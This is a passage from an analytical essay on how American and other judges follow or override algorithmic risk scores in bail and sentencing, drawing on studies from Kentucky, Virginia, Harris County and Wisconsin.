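France and Brazil have legal limits that go further than a caution to the judge. French law bars court decisions based on an automated assessment of someone's personality. This might apply more easily to COMPAS, which asks about a person's life and associates, than to the PSA. Because the law covers only decisions "based on" such an assessment, a judge could still read a score and then say that the decision rested on other grounds, as Judge Horne did in Loomis's case. A ban on showing judges the score would prevent this.

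Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the country's courts, set rules for artificial intelligence in the judiciary in its *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025). The passages quoted by Itabira Online, a local news site, forbid AI that evaluates people's personality traits, characteristics or behaviour to assess or predict the commission of crimes. Reoffending scores predict crimes, so the ban appears to cover them. On that reading, it would also rule out a hidden score that only triggers a report, as in Pennsylvania. Missing a hearing is not necessarily a crime, but the rules also prohibit AI that ranks people by their behaviour or social situation, which might cover a scale that predicts missed court dates. The rules may not cover a points table that a clerk adds up by hand, if such a table does not count as AI.

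### The prediction that remains

The main reply to all these proposals is that a judge without a score still has to make a prediction. A New Jersey judge must decide whether any conditions would bring the defendant back to court and keep other people safe. In the earlier notation, withholding the score removes Ŷ_M but leaves Ŷ_H, the judge's own forecast, which nobody writes down. The list of past arrests stays in the file, so the same biased policing data can still influence the judge. Researchers could check the PSA in Pennington County because the scores were on record, but they could not check a judge's unwritten forecast in the same way. Green himself calls it imprudent to reject algorithms entirely and rely only on human judgment.

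Opponents of scores can answer that a judge's forecast at least does not look like science, and that a defendant can argue with the judge who made it. But the defendant can argue only with what the judge says aloud. A court that withholds scores could reduce this problem by requiring judges to record their own percentage estimates, while a clerk calculates the score and keeps it hidden from the judge. This would make the hearing only slightly longer, and researchers could later compare both forecasts with what released defendants did.

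The reply is weaker when the law does not require a prediction. Before trial, the judge usually has to assess the risk of flight or a new offence. At sentencing, however, a legislature could tell judges to base the length of a sentence on the crime alone and use assessments only to choose treatment. A judge might still be influenced by a private guess about the future, but would no longer have a legal reason to act on it.

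## Does the judge or the score prevail in practice?

Most American judges are free to reject a risk score's recommendation, and they often do, though Louisiana's parole board must follow a bad score. In several courts that researchers have studied, judges went against the recommendation more often than they followed it. The rates vary widely, partly because "following" a recommendation means something different in each place.

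| Place | What counts as following | How often judges followed |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Releasing a low- or moderate-risk defendant without money bail | 37% for the median judge |
| Harris County, Texas | Accepting pretrial staff's recommendation to release | As low as 34% |
| Chicago | Making the pretrial decision that the tool indicated | 15% |
| Virginia | Giving a low-risk offender an alternative to the prison or jail term in the guidelines | 42% |
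| Dane County, Wisconsin | Making the bail decision that the PSA recommended | 70% |

### Pretrial release in Kentucky, Harris County and Chicago

A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. By default, defendants whom the tool rated as low or moderate risk were to be released immediately without paying money bail, unless the judge decided otherwise. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), full compliance with this default would have raised the release rate for these defendants from 63% to 100%, but it rose only to 67%. Within a couple of years, the rate had dropped below its level before the law.

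How closely judges appear to follow the score depends on the measure. The default for low- and moderate-risk defendants was release without payment. About two-thirds of these defendants got out of jail before trial, but many had to pay first. The median judge granted release without payment to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, overruling the default for the other 63%. Individual judges' rates ranged from almost zero to more than 70%.

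The law had a larger effect on who had to pay. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, and by more among those at low or moderate risk. Since total releases in that group rose by only 4 points, most of the people who benefited would probably have found the money anyway. More than half of the 13-point gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson said this was because judges "were going back to their prior ways".

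In 2013 the Kentucky Supreme Court tried to tighten the default by requiring judges to give written reasons when they set cash bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some judges wrote only "flight risk" or "danger". Release rates rose again for a while and then fell, so a requirement like New Jersey's did not produce lasting compliance in Kentucky.

In a class action against cash bail for misdemeanours in Harris County, a federal court found that judges departed from recommendations to release as much as 66% of the time. The recommendations came from staff in the county's pretrial services department, so the figure does not directly measure how often judges disagreed with a score. The system it describes also no longer exists. The county settled the case in 2019, and most people charged with misdemeanours there can now leave jail without paying.

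The settlement is still in force, although a federal appeals court overturned parts of its own earlier decision in the case in 2023, reasoning that federal courts should largely stay out of pending state prosecutions. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton asked the court in 2025 to end the settlement, and four of the county's judges joined him. According to *Harris County’s cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld* (Nguyen, 2026), Judge Lee Rosenthal refused on October 5, 2026, because they had waited too long after the appeals ruling.

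The Chicago figure comes from a journalist's review of more than 1,500 cases in 2016, when the tool was new there. Judges went against the tool 85% of the time. The gap was widest for gun possession, where judges set bail for 98% of suspects and the tool recommended it in about 5% of cases.

### What Virginia's judges do and what they say

Virginia uses a risk tool at sentencing for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. It covers only those for whom the state's guidelines call for prison or jail, and it recommends an alternative for those it rates as low risk. For someone facing prison, a shorter term in a local jail counts as an alternative, so a judge can follow the recommendation and still jail the person.

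In the 2016 fiscal year, judges gave an alternative sentence to 42% of the people the tool rated as low risk. Individual judges' rates ranged from 7% to 85%. Stevenson and Doleac found a similar pattern over a longer period, with the median judge diverting about 40%. The overall diversion rate barely changed after the state adopted the tool.

Judges say they pay more attention to the tool than these figures suggest. Between November 2017 and January 2018, 85 of Virginia's 161 circuit judges answered an anonymous postal survey. Eight in ten said that a sentence for these offences should reflect the risk of another crime as well as blame, and eight in ten were familiar with the tool. About half said they always or almost always considered its result, and about a third said they usually did. But about half also said they relied equally on the tool and their own experience, and about a third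 relied mainly on experience. One judge admitted to paying very little attention to the worksheets and compared using them to consulting a psychic.

Virginia does not require judges to give reasons when they refuse a low-risk offender an alternative, and the survey also asked about such a requirement. Six in ten respondents thought it would lead to more alternatives, yet two-thirds opposed it. Several objected to the time it would take, which one put at 3 to 10 minutes per sentencing. Nearly half the state's circuit judges did not reply, and those who ignore the tool may have been less inclined to do so.

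### Agreement without influence

A low rate of agreement is good evidence that judges do not treat a recommendation as an order. A high rate is much harder to interpret, because a judge who does what the tool recommends might have done the same without it. Most of the facts behind a score are already in the judge's file. For example, a judge will usually release a first-time defendant on a minor charge, and the tool will usually recommend release.

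A little algebra shows how wide the range of explanations is. Let a be the share of cases in which the judge would have chosen the recommended course without seeing the recommendation. Let s be the share of the remaining cases in which seeing it changes the judge's mind. If a recommendation never puts a judge off a course she already favoured, the rate of agreement is

a + (1 − a) × s

In Dane County the agreement rate was about 70%. It would be 70% if judges would have agreed with the tool that often anyway and the tool never changed a decision (a = 0.7, s = 0). It would also be 70% if judges would have agreed only 40% of the time and the tool changed their decision in half of the other cases (a = 0.4, s = 0.5), which is 30 decisions out of every 100. The agreement rate alone doesn't show which of these happened.

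Virginia's judges agreed with the risk tool in about 61% of cases. By a rough estimate, they would have agreed in about 52% if they had given out the same number of alternatives by lottery, without looking at a score. Agreement here means giving an alternative to someone in the low-risk group, or an ordinary prison or jail term to someone in the higher-risk group, for whom the tool recommended no alternative. Judges gave alternatives to 42% of the low-risk group and 23% of the higher-risk group.

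The score may not explain the other nine points either. Virginia's tool relies on facts such as age, past felony convictions and past incarceration, and judges gave weight to a person's record long before anyone scored it. Judges also gave alternatives to 40% of the people for whom the state's files contained no risk result, almost the same share as in the low-risk group. This is only weak evidence that judges can reach similar results without a score, because some of those judges may have seen one that was never recorded in the files.

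Judges in Broward County, Florida, receive COMPAS scores before trial. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, found that people with higher scores spent slightly longer in jail before trial. They point out that people with high scores may be poorer and less able to pay a bond, which would produce the same pattern even if no judge looked at the scores. John Hurley, who ran most of the county's release hearings, said he had found the scores helpful as a new judge but had not relied on them "in a couple years".

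Even the judge may not know whether a score affected his decision. After two teenagers took a child's bicycle and scooter, Judge Hurley raised their bond from the recommended $0 to $1,000 each, and they spent two nights in jail. One had a high risk score and the other a medium one. When reporters asked whether the scores had affected his decision, he could not remember the case.

### Decisions with and without a score

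To measure a score's influence, researchers have to compare what a judge decides alone with what a judge decides with the tool's advice (D_H and D_H+M in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation). Nobody can observe both decisions in the same case, so researchers compare similar groups of cases, often from before and after a court adopts a tool. Kentucky's estimate of 4 points comes from this kind of comparison, and it could be wrong if something else changed in 2011, such as the kinds of people the police arrested.

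An unchanged overall rate can also hide a tool's influence. If a tool led judges to release ten low-risk defendants they would have jailed, and to jail ten high-risk defendants they would have released, the release rate would stay the same even though twenty decisions had changed. The Kentucky estimate partly avoids this problem because it covers only people for whom the tool favoured release.

Viljoen and colleagues (2019) pooled 22 observational studies of risk tools and, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found small reductions in incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and reoffending (odds ratio 0.85). An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome with and without the tool, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. "Small" may understate the reduction in incarceration, since a court that would otherwise lock up 50 of every 100 people would lock up about 39 at that ratio. The quality of the studies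 is a better reason for caution, because more than half had a serious risk of bias and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low.

Pennsylvania's parole board began to receive forecasts from the machine-learning system in 2013. The criminologist Richard Berk compared decisions made with and without the forecasts and found that the board released roughly the same proportion of prisoners either way. In a laboratory experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) observed the effect of algorithmic advice more directly by letting participants make a prediction and then revise it. The advice led participants to change their prediction in 7% of cases.

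Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this literature that risk tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and they find no sign that judges rely on the tools too heavily. Several studies report frequent overrides, including one of bail judges by Angelova and colleagues (2025). In Virginia, the tool's influence shrank over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that good studies cover only a few tools.

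I would have more confidence in the first conclusion than in the second.

Most of the override rates come from tools that recommended leniency, and they show how often judges refused to be lenient. They provide little evidence of whether a high score makes judges harsher. In Virginia, about 77% of the higher-risk group received the ordinary prison or jail term, compared with 58% of the low-risk group, but that gap could reflect the score, the person's record or both.

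### A judge who followed the score

In Paul Zilly's case, a risk score led to a harsher sentence. Zilly, a 48-year-old construction worker in Wisconsin, had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor recommended a year in county jail followed by supervision, and Zilly's lawyer agreed to a plea deal. At the sentencing hearing in February 2013, Judge James Babler had COMPAS scores that put Zilly at high risk of violent crime and medium risk of reoffending in general. Babler called the assessment "about as bad as it could be". He rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison and three years of supervision.

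Zilly appealed, and his public defender called the creator of COMPAS, Tim Brennan, as a witness. Brennan testified that he had not designed it for sentencing and did not like the idea of a decision resting on it alone. Babler then cut the prison term to 18 months and said he would probably have imposed that term originally without COMPAS.

This is rare evidence because a judge stated his own D_H, the sentence he would have given without the score. By his account, the score added six months, which is only part of the difference between the plea deal and the original sentence, because he would have exceeded the recommended year anyway. He was still guessing about a hypothetical decision, nine months later and after hearing the tool's creator express doubts. Judge Horne, by contrast, said the score had made no difference in Loomis, and an outsider cannot verify either statement. Babler's is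 somewhat more credible because he was admitting a mistake and changed the sentence to correct it.

Such admissions have probably become rarer. Since *Loomis*, Wisconsin judges have not been allowed to use a risk score to decide how severe a sentence should be, so a judge who spoke as Babler did would give the defendant a ground for appeal. A lack of similar statements after 2016 would therefore not show that scores had stopped affecting sentences.

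Spain may offer a broader exception to the American pattern. Police there use the VioGén system to assess the danger to victims of domestic violence, and prison staff in Catalonia use RisCanvi to assess prisoners. Officials reportedly change few of the scores that either system produces. That could mean that they defer to the software, that they would have reached the same rating themselves, or that changing a rating takes more work than accepting it. How often officials change scores is also a different measure from those in the American studies, because a Kentucky judge who demands bail from a low-risk defendant rejects the recommendation without changing the score.

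### Changes before the hearing

All these rates are calculated as if the recommendation came straight from the tool, but a pretrial officer may have altered it before the judge sees it. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. Virginia's pretrial tool, which is separate from its sentencing tool, relies partly on answers from a jail interview, which officers have to interpret. One officer counted a defendant as employed if he worked 20 hours a week in any job, while a colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and did not count odd jobs.

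Some officers adjust the answers on purpose. One told Riley that when a defendant was near the cutoff between two recommendations, he would "play with" the entries for employment and drug history to see whether the result changed. It usually didn't, but when it did, he sometimes kept the new answer if he thought it legitimate. The judge would see only the final score and have no reason to suspect that another was possible.

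Officers can also disagree with the tool openly by recording their own recommendation with a short written justification. Under state guidelines, they should do this in no more than 15% of cases. Officers can get around the limit by leaving the tool's recommendation unchanged and describing "aggravating" or "mitigating" circumstances in the report, which may influence the judge just as much.

Pretrial officers' reasons for departing from the tool's recommendation were not always about the risks it measures. Some opposed releasing people addicted to heroin because they feared an overdose. Others feared blame. One officer recommended no bond for people charged with rape, whatever the tool recommended, so that if a defendant was released and raped someone else, the decision to release would have been the judge's. If the judge instead detains a defendant the tool recommended releasing, the judge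 has rejected the tool's recommendation but is recorded as agreeing with pretrial staff.

Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 defendants, an officer changes 15 of the recommendations to detention, and the judge follows the officer every time. The judge has then followed 100% of the officer's recommendations but 85% of the tool's. If the officer had changed the interview answers instead, both rates would be 100%, because no record of the original result would exist. Riley's interviews show that these practices happen but not how often, so nobody can correct the published rates for them.

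Centralised scoring removes some of this discretion. In Kentucky, state-run call centres calculate PSA scores, which don't require an interview. But officers there also write reports on a defendant's finances, conduct and past drug use, and can choose details that make release or detention look more sensible.

### When the displayed score is wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see whether people follow a score that is plainly wrong. The researchers studied call screeners rather than judges. Screeners answer a child welfare hotline and decide which reports to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a score from 1 to 20, based on the family's official records. If the part of the score that predicts a child's removal from home reached 18, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

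For some time the software miscalculated some of the score's inputs, often recording a zero where the files contained a different value. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were wrong enough to put a family on the wrong side of the threshold for mandatory investigation. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen and the decisions they had made.

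The screeners' decisions changed after the tool arrived, so it did influence them. But they were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval, which is evidence against blind deference. However, the screeners had resources that a bail judge may lack. They heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves, including entries the software had missed. The scores were also wrong because they had been miscalculated. A screener who notices that a score ignores a family's history may still be unable to spot a correctly calculated score that will turn out to be a bad forecast.

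The result also suggests that agreement rates overstate the tool's influence. To resist a wrong score without knowing that it was wrong, the screeners must have formed some view of the risk from other information. When the score was right, that information would often have led them to the same decision, so an agreement rate would include choices that they would have made without the tool.

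## Why judges follow or reject a score

The Allegheny County screeners resisted wrong scores because they knew other things about the family. A judge who rejects a score can give the same reason. But she may also have an aim the tool doesn't account for, want to avoid blame, be biased against some defendants, or decide as she always has without looking at the score. An override based on better information may be worth keeping and one based on fear of bad publicity probably isn't, but they look the same in a court's statistics. Knes, Lowder and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-study examination of criminal-legal professionals' use of risk assessments in pretrial decision-making*, note that few studies have examined why judges do not regularly follow pretrial tools. Most existing studies can rule out only some of the possible reasons.

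### Facts outside the database

The written reasons of magistrates in Harris County are some of the most direct evidence that judges act on facts a score leaves out. Manchanda and colleagues could not explain about 18% of the rulings with simple rules, and the paperwork for a sample of 100 of these shows some of the missing facts. One magistrate released a defendant who said he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. A tool that counts missed hearings would have added points for that absence. The magistrate had better information than such a tool, and someone can check the defendant's account against jail records, so the example comes close to Meehl's broken leg.

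Other cases are less clear. In the database, two men faced the same class of charge for assaulting a family member. One had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, and the other had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child. The magistrate released the first man without requiring payment but not the second, because the second attack was worse. The magistrate could have treated severity as a sign of danger or as a reason to punish, and wrote that the second man was a risk to his wife. But Harris County's rules require a finding of danger or flight risk before a magistrate demands money for release in such a case, so the magistrate would probably have cited risk whatever the real motive was.

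Because the court data did not include a risk score, Manchanda and colleagues measured how often magistrates departed from their own usual patterns. They could not tell how often unrecorded facts lead a judge to override a score.

### Kentucky's recommendation without a new forecast

If judges used a tool only for its forecast, adding a recommendation based on a forecast they already had should not change their decisions. Albright (2025) tested this in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, using about 131,000 Kentucky bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013.

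Kentucky's pretrial officers scored each defendant on 12 yes-or-no questions. Scores of 0 to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. An officer then phoned a judge, described the case and could mention the risk level but not the points. A law that took effect on June 8, 2011 recommended release without payment, which Albright calls "lenient bail", as the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk. The scoring did not change, so the law gave judges a recommendation but no new forecast.

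Albright models a judge whose only concern is damage to her own reputation. Let p be the chance that a defendant will miss court or be rearrested after lenient bail, and q the chance that he will stay in jail if the judge demands money. Let K_M be the cost to the judge when a lenient decision goes wrong, and K_D the cost to her of having someone sit in jail. She demands money when

p × K_M > q × K_D

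or, equivalently, when

p > q × K_D / K_M

This resembles the earlier threshold for detention, except that the harms now fall on the judge instead of the defendant or a victim. Requiring money bail is fairly safe for her. If the defendant pays and then commits a crime, her strictness looks justified. If he stays in jail, nobody can show that he would have behaved well.

Suppose that half of the people who face money bail stay in jail, and that a lenient decision gone wrong is five times as bad for the judge as a detention. She then demands money bail whenever the risk is above 10%. If the score comes with a recommendation of lenient bail, she can share the blame by pointing out that the legislature advised it. If that halves K_M, the harm to her from a lenient decision gone wrong, her threshold rises to 20%. She now releases a defendant with a 15% risk without requiring money, although her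 estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

The model predicts that judges will grant lenient bail more often to low- and moderate-risk defendants, with no change for high-risk ones, and the Kentucky data fit this prediction. Before the law, judges granted lenient bail in 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases. That rate then rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the rate for high-risk cases, which barely changed.

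Albright looked more closely at the border between moderate and high risk, because a person with 13 points differs little from a person with 14. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to grant lenient bail just below the border than just above it. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, partly because judges heard "moderate" on one side and "high" on the other. She could attribute the other 6.2 percentage points to the recommendation. That is an increase of about 40% relative to the 16% of people with 14 points who received lenient bail.

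The law also required discussion of the risk level, which some judges may not have heard before. To allow for this, Albright used the border between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which implies that judges had already been using risk levels in about 80% of cases, though this figure is rough because it depends on less than three months of data from before the law. Subtracting the largest possible effect of newly heard labels lowers the estimate from 6.2 points to 4.6, so her final range for marginal cases is an increase of 30 to 40%.

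A simpler check supports the result. About 7% of cases involved a misdemeanour and a defendant with no risk points. Judges can see that such defendants are low risk without a tool, yet the rate of lenient bail rose for this group too, by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

#### What the recommendation changed

Albright's design separates a forecast from a recommendation well, but does not show why the recommendation worked. She calls the results "consistent with" lower liability for judges and offers anecdotes in support. For instance, judges in New York City reportedly often said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to.

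There are at least two other explanations. A judge might accept that the legislature has the authority to decide how much risk is tolerable, and adopt its threshold out of respect for the law. The threshold was a policy decision. By Albright's calculation, a recommendation designed to keep lenient bail at its old level would have applied only to people with fewer than 4 points, but the state set the threshold at 14. Or the judge might have wanted to avoid the small nuisance of giving the officer a reason for rejecting the recommendation. A few words were enough, but in a phone call lasting a few minutes, even that could affect the decision in a close case.

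The later decline in lenient bail also complicates the blame explanation. Much of Kentucky's initial increase had disappeared by 2016, although the law could still have protected judges from blame. Blame may have mattered less than the attention officials paid to the reform when it was new, or judges may have found that the law protected them less than they had hoped. Albright's data end in 2013, so they cannot settle the question.

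### Elections and reputation

Elections provide a more direct test of self-protection because they briefly change a judge's exposure to blame without changing the tool. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges in competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but their behaviour soon returned to normal. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

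A judge's general outlook, training and prejudices are unlikely to change for a few weeks and then change back. There is also no obvious reason for judges to have less private information in favour of defendants just before an election. Public pressure is therefore the most likely cause, but the researchers cannot tell whether judges fear losing office or sincerely wish to do what voters want. The judges may also have paid no more attention to the tool than usual. A judge who becomes stricter with people who have long records will agree with more detention recommendations even if she never reads them.

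Public pressure can also lead judges to reject a tool's recommendation. In an earlier paper, summarised in Esthappan's *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges were more likely to depart from scores in a harsh direction after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime while on release. Judges became harsher under scrutiny in both studies, but whether that meant following or rejecting the tool depended on what it recommended.

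Esthappan asked judges about these pressures, interviewing 27 of the 61 who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts between July 2022 and July 2023. Esthappan also interviewed 46 pretrial officers, public defenders and prosecutors, and spent 50 hours watching hearings in one of the courts. The judges described competing demands to get through heavy caseloads, protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions, and follow the law under public scrutiny. They used scores selectively, and often cited them to justify punitive conditions that eased the conflict between these demands.

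*Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (techyes, 2024), an account of the research, reports that judges often deferred to the score when they thought a charge had more to do with poverty or addiction than with public safety, because a mistake would do little harm to their reputation. One judge compared this role to calling "balls and strikes", as a baseball umpire does.

If judges cite scores mainly when the scores suit them, a reference to the score in a ruling is poor evidence that it influenced the decision. The interviews reveal motives that court data cannot, but only if judges understand their own motives and are willing to admit them to a stranger. A judge who overrides a score out of fear, for example, may sincerely believe she did so because of something she noticed about the defendant.

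Self-protection also can't explain every pattern of overrides. A judge who cared only about avoiding blame would rarely reject advice to detain, because the public would notice a mistaken release. Yet *Risk Assessment as Policy*, David Hausman's study of immigration detention, cites an example in which criminal court judges overrode more than half of detention recommendations and only 12% of release recommendations. By contrast, the officers he studied at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) almost never overrode their tool's recommendation to detain. Hausman suggests that they may lack the independence to do so. A judge with a secure position is perhaps freer to reject a harsh recommendation than an employee of the detaining agency.

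### Young defendants in Virginia

Some judges depart from a score because they want something other than lower risk. Evidence comes from Virginia, where Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, measured what happened to felony sentences after the state adopted risk assessment. The 2019 working-paper version reported that judges responded to the scores, giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower ones. But it found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and the published version reports no detectable reduction in incarceration either.

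They attribute this partly to judges using their discretion to give young defendants systematically lenient sentences, despite young people's high risk of reoffending. Youth is one of the facts that can raise predicted risk while supporting a lighter punishment. In Pennsylvania's sentencing tool, for example, being under 21 adds 5 points on a scale that ends at 18, while being over 49 adds none. Yet courts commonly treat youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they consider a 20-year-old less blameworthy than a 50-year-old who does the same thing. A judge could therefore agree with every number in the tool and still reject its result.

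Stevenson and Doleac also simulated judges strictly following the recommendations. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) reports that young people would have received longer sentences. By departing from the tool's recommendations, judges prevented some of the harm it could have done and lost some of its potential benefits. Whether that was a good trade depends on how much a defendant's youth should excuse a crime, which can't be determined from data on reoffending.

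The pattern rules out random noise, such as a judge's fatigue, which would not favour one age group so consistently. Private information is also a weaker explanation than usual, because the tool already counts age. Still, judges may more often see hopeful facts about young defendants, such as a parent in the courtroom who offers them a home. Judges may also believe that prison makes a young person more likely to offend again, and a score based on past records does not predict the effect of the sentence. The evidence supports Stevenson and Doleac's description of the departures as "suggestive of alternative objectives", but no stronger claim.

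Virginia's judges appeared to use the scores less over time, which a conflict over aims does not easily explain. Judges presumably held much the same views about youth when the tool was new, so any objection to how it treated young people should have been there from the start.

Judges also differ in how they weigh age. Manchanda and colleagues found that age helped to predict the rulings of all 21 Harris County magistrates, but the researchers' rules for two of the magistrates gave different results in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. So even if judges are more lenient to young people on average, some may be harsher to them.

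### Racial gaps at equal scores

According to Pruss's summary of the Virginia research, judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score. In an earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) found that Kentucky's 2011 recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. Lenient bail increased for both groups, but less for Black defendants. The 2025 version leaves out this analysis.

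Albright traced the Kentucky result mainly to differences between judges. Those who served populations with more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendations at all. Pruss instead describes the result, roughly, as judges ignoring a lenient recommendation more readily when the defendant is Black.

A made-up example shows how this can produce a racial gap. Two judges each receive 100 recommendations of lenient bail. Judge A follows 60 and Judge B follows 20, and neither treats Black and white defendants differently.

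| | Black defendants given lenient bail | White defendants given lenient bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 6 of 10 | 54 of 90 |
| Judge B | 8 of 40 | 12 of 60 |
| Both judges | 14 of 50 (28%) | 66 of 150 (44%) |

The overall gap is 16 points, although neither courtroom has one. Training Judge B to treat the races equally would not narrow the gap, because Judge B already does. To narrow it, the state would have to get Judge B to follow the recommendations more often, or find out why Judge B resists them.

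The gap could still reflect racial bias, because Judge B's severity might be a response to the large number of Black defendants in the area. Albright suggests that recommendations may give judges less political cover in more racially mixed places. If judges there expect the public to react more harshly when a released Black defendant commits a crime, then by protecting themselves they would pass the public's prejudice on to defendants, even if they had none themselves.

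Judges may also treat defendants with equal scores differently because of facts the score leaves out. Two people with the same score may face charges of different seriousness, or have different lawyers or plea deals. If these facts differ between racial groups, a racial gap will appear even when judges ignore race. But a judge who corrected scores for unequal policing would be more lenient toward a Black defendant than toward a white defendant with the same score, which is the opposite of what the researchers found.

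To isolate bias, researchers would need to compare how the same judge treats Black and white defendants whose cases match on everything the judge could see. Neither the Virginia nor the Kentucky comparison does this. For 12 of the 21 magistrates in Harris County, whether a defendant was African American ranked among the 15 most useful variables for predicting the magistrate's decisions. That is a reason to investigate those magistrates, but it doesn't show that race caused their decisions, because race may be correlated with something missing from the data that did.

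When judges depart from a tool's score, they can narrow racial gaps as well as widen them. Pruss cites research on the Allegheny County hotline, where the screeners' own judgments produced a smaller gap between Black and white children than the tool's scores alone would have.

### Intuition, routine and indifference

The explanations so far assume that the judge considers the score and decides what to do with it. *The Intuitive-Override Model* (DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with judges in three places that use the PSA, and on a theory that gives deliberation a smaller role. Judges make dozens of release decisions in a session, so they usually rely on quick intuition formed by experience, which deliberate thought can interrupt and correct.

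The word "override" in the title therefore has almost the opposite of its usual meaning in this debate. The judge overrides her own hunch, and the PSA is one of the things that might prompt her to question it. The theory comes from Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, who ran experiments in which trial judges made the same kinds of mistakes as other people, such as being swayed by an arbitrary number. DeMichele and colleagues used the theory to interpret their interviews but did not test it, so the interviews can't show whether a score makes judges stop and think.

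The judges described a tension between the PSA's statistics and their own attempts to learn about a defendant's life. They also looked at past crimes and violence to assess how blameworthy a defendant was, although the law is supposed to exclude punishment from bail hearings. The same record also predicts reoffending, so a judge who reads it may not know whether blame or risk influenced her decision.

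In an earlier national survey led by DeMichele and cited by Esthappan, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores, while 79% said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16% usually followed the recommendations or reached the same decisions without usually agreeing with the scores. Some may have wanted protection from blame, and others may have had their own reasons for the same decision.

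Manchanda and colleagues set aside the rulings they could not explain, then fitted a short decision tree to each magistrate in Harris County, with at most five questions in a row about facts such as age and pending cases. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions. Leaving out the unexplained rulings makes the match look better, but most of these magistrates still seem to apply something like a private formula, and the formulas differ from one magistrate to another.

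That suggests many overrides occur simply because a judge follows her own formula and it gives a different answer from the tool's. These cases count as disagreements in the statistics even if she noticed nothing special about the defendant and never thought about the score. Her formula could reflect sound experience, a particular view of punishment, caution or prejudice. A decision tree shows which facts a magistrate's rulings track, but not why the magistrate gives them weight.

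Pennsylvania's judges mostly ignore their sentencing risk tool, which shows them a flag but no score. Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties, along with probation officers and staff of the Commission on Sentencing. The judges called the tool "useless", "boring" and "a waste of time". The Commission's own early analysis found that the tool had no effect on sentencing. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to talk, and she thinks they probably knew more about risk tools than most judges, so the others may pay the flag even less attention.

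Psychologists might call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is known to be more accurate. Pruss argues that the label doesn't fit, because even judges who strongly supported risk assessment had no use for this version of it. She blames the organisation around the judges:

- Counties already had their own customs about when to order a pre-sentence report, which is the extra information the flag recommends.
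- The flag gave judges very little information once the Commission had removed the risk labels.
- Judges received poor information about what the tool was and how to use it.

These causes have little to do with any particular defendant. A judge who ignores the flag because her county orders a report in every case, or because nobody explained it to her, is not disputing the estimated risk, the threshold or the purpose of the sentence. A researcher who counted her decision as an override would record a disagreement that never happened. *Risk Roulette* (Robson, 2024) similarly argues that research on pretrial tools concentrates on the attitudes of individual judges and neglects the laws, policies and procedures that determine what they can do with a score. If Pruss is right about Pennsylvania, a more accurate formula would not change judges' behaviour there, because they would still see the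 same flag on the form.

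## Who is right more often when judge and score disagree?

A judge can have a good reason for rejecting a score and still be wrong about the defendant, or reject it out of fear and turn out to be right. Checking what the defendant did after an override can show who was right, but only if the judge released him against the tool's advice. If she jailed him against its advice, nobody learns whether he would have missed court or committed a crime.

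### Outcomes that nobody sees

Researchers can observe an outcome only for the defendants a judge releases, which they call the problem of selective labels. Suppose Judge B hears 1,000 cases. She releases 800 defendants, and police later arrest 104 of them, or 13%. She jails the other 200. No one can tell from her records how many of those 200 would have committed crimes if released. The number could be anywhere from zero, which would mean she jailed them all needlessly, to 200, which would mean she was right to jail every one.

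One fix is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released people with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Stevenson and Doleac did this in their Virginia simulation. The assumption fails if judges respond to facts outside the database, U in the earlier notation. If Judge B jails people who have made credible threats, her detainees are riskier than their scores suggest, and the assumption would hide the skill that researchers want to measure. According to *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018), estimates that ignore such information may be badly biased.

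A better fix uses the differences in strictness between judges. Many courts give each case to whichever judge is on duty, so over time strict and lenient judges receive much the same mix of defendants. Suppose Judges A and C each hear 1,000 cases from the same pool as Judge B.

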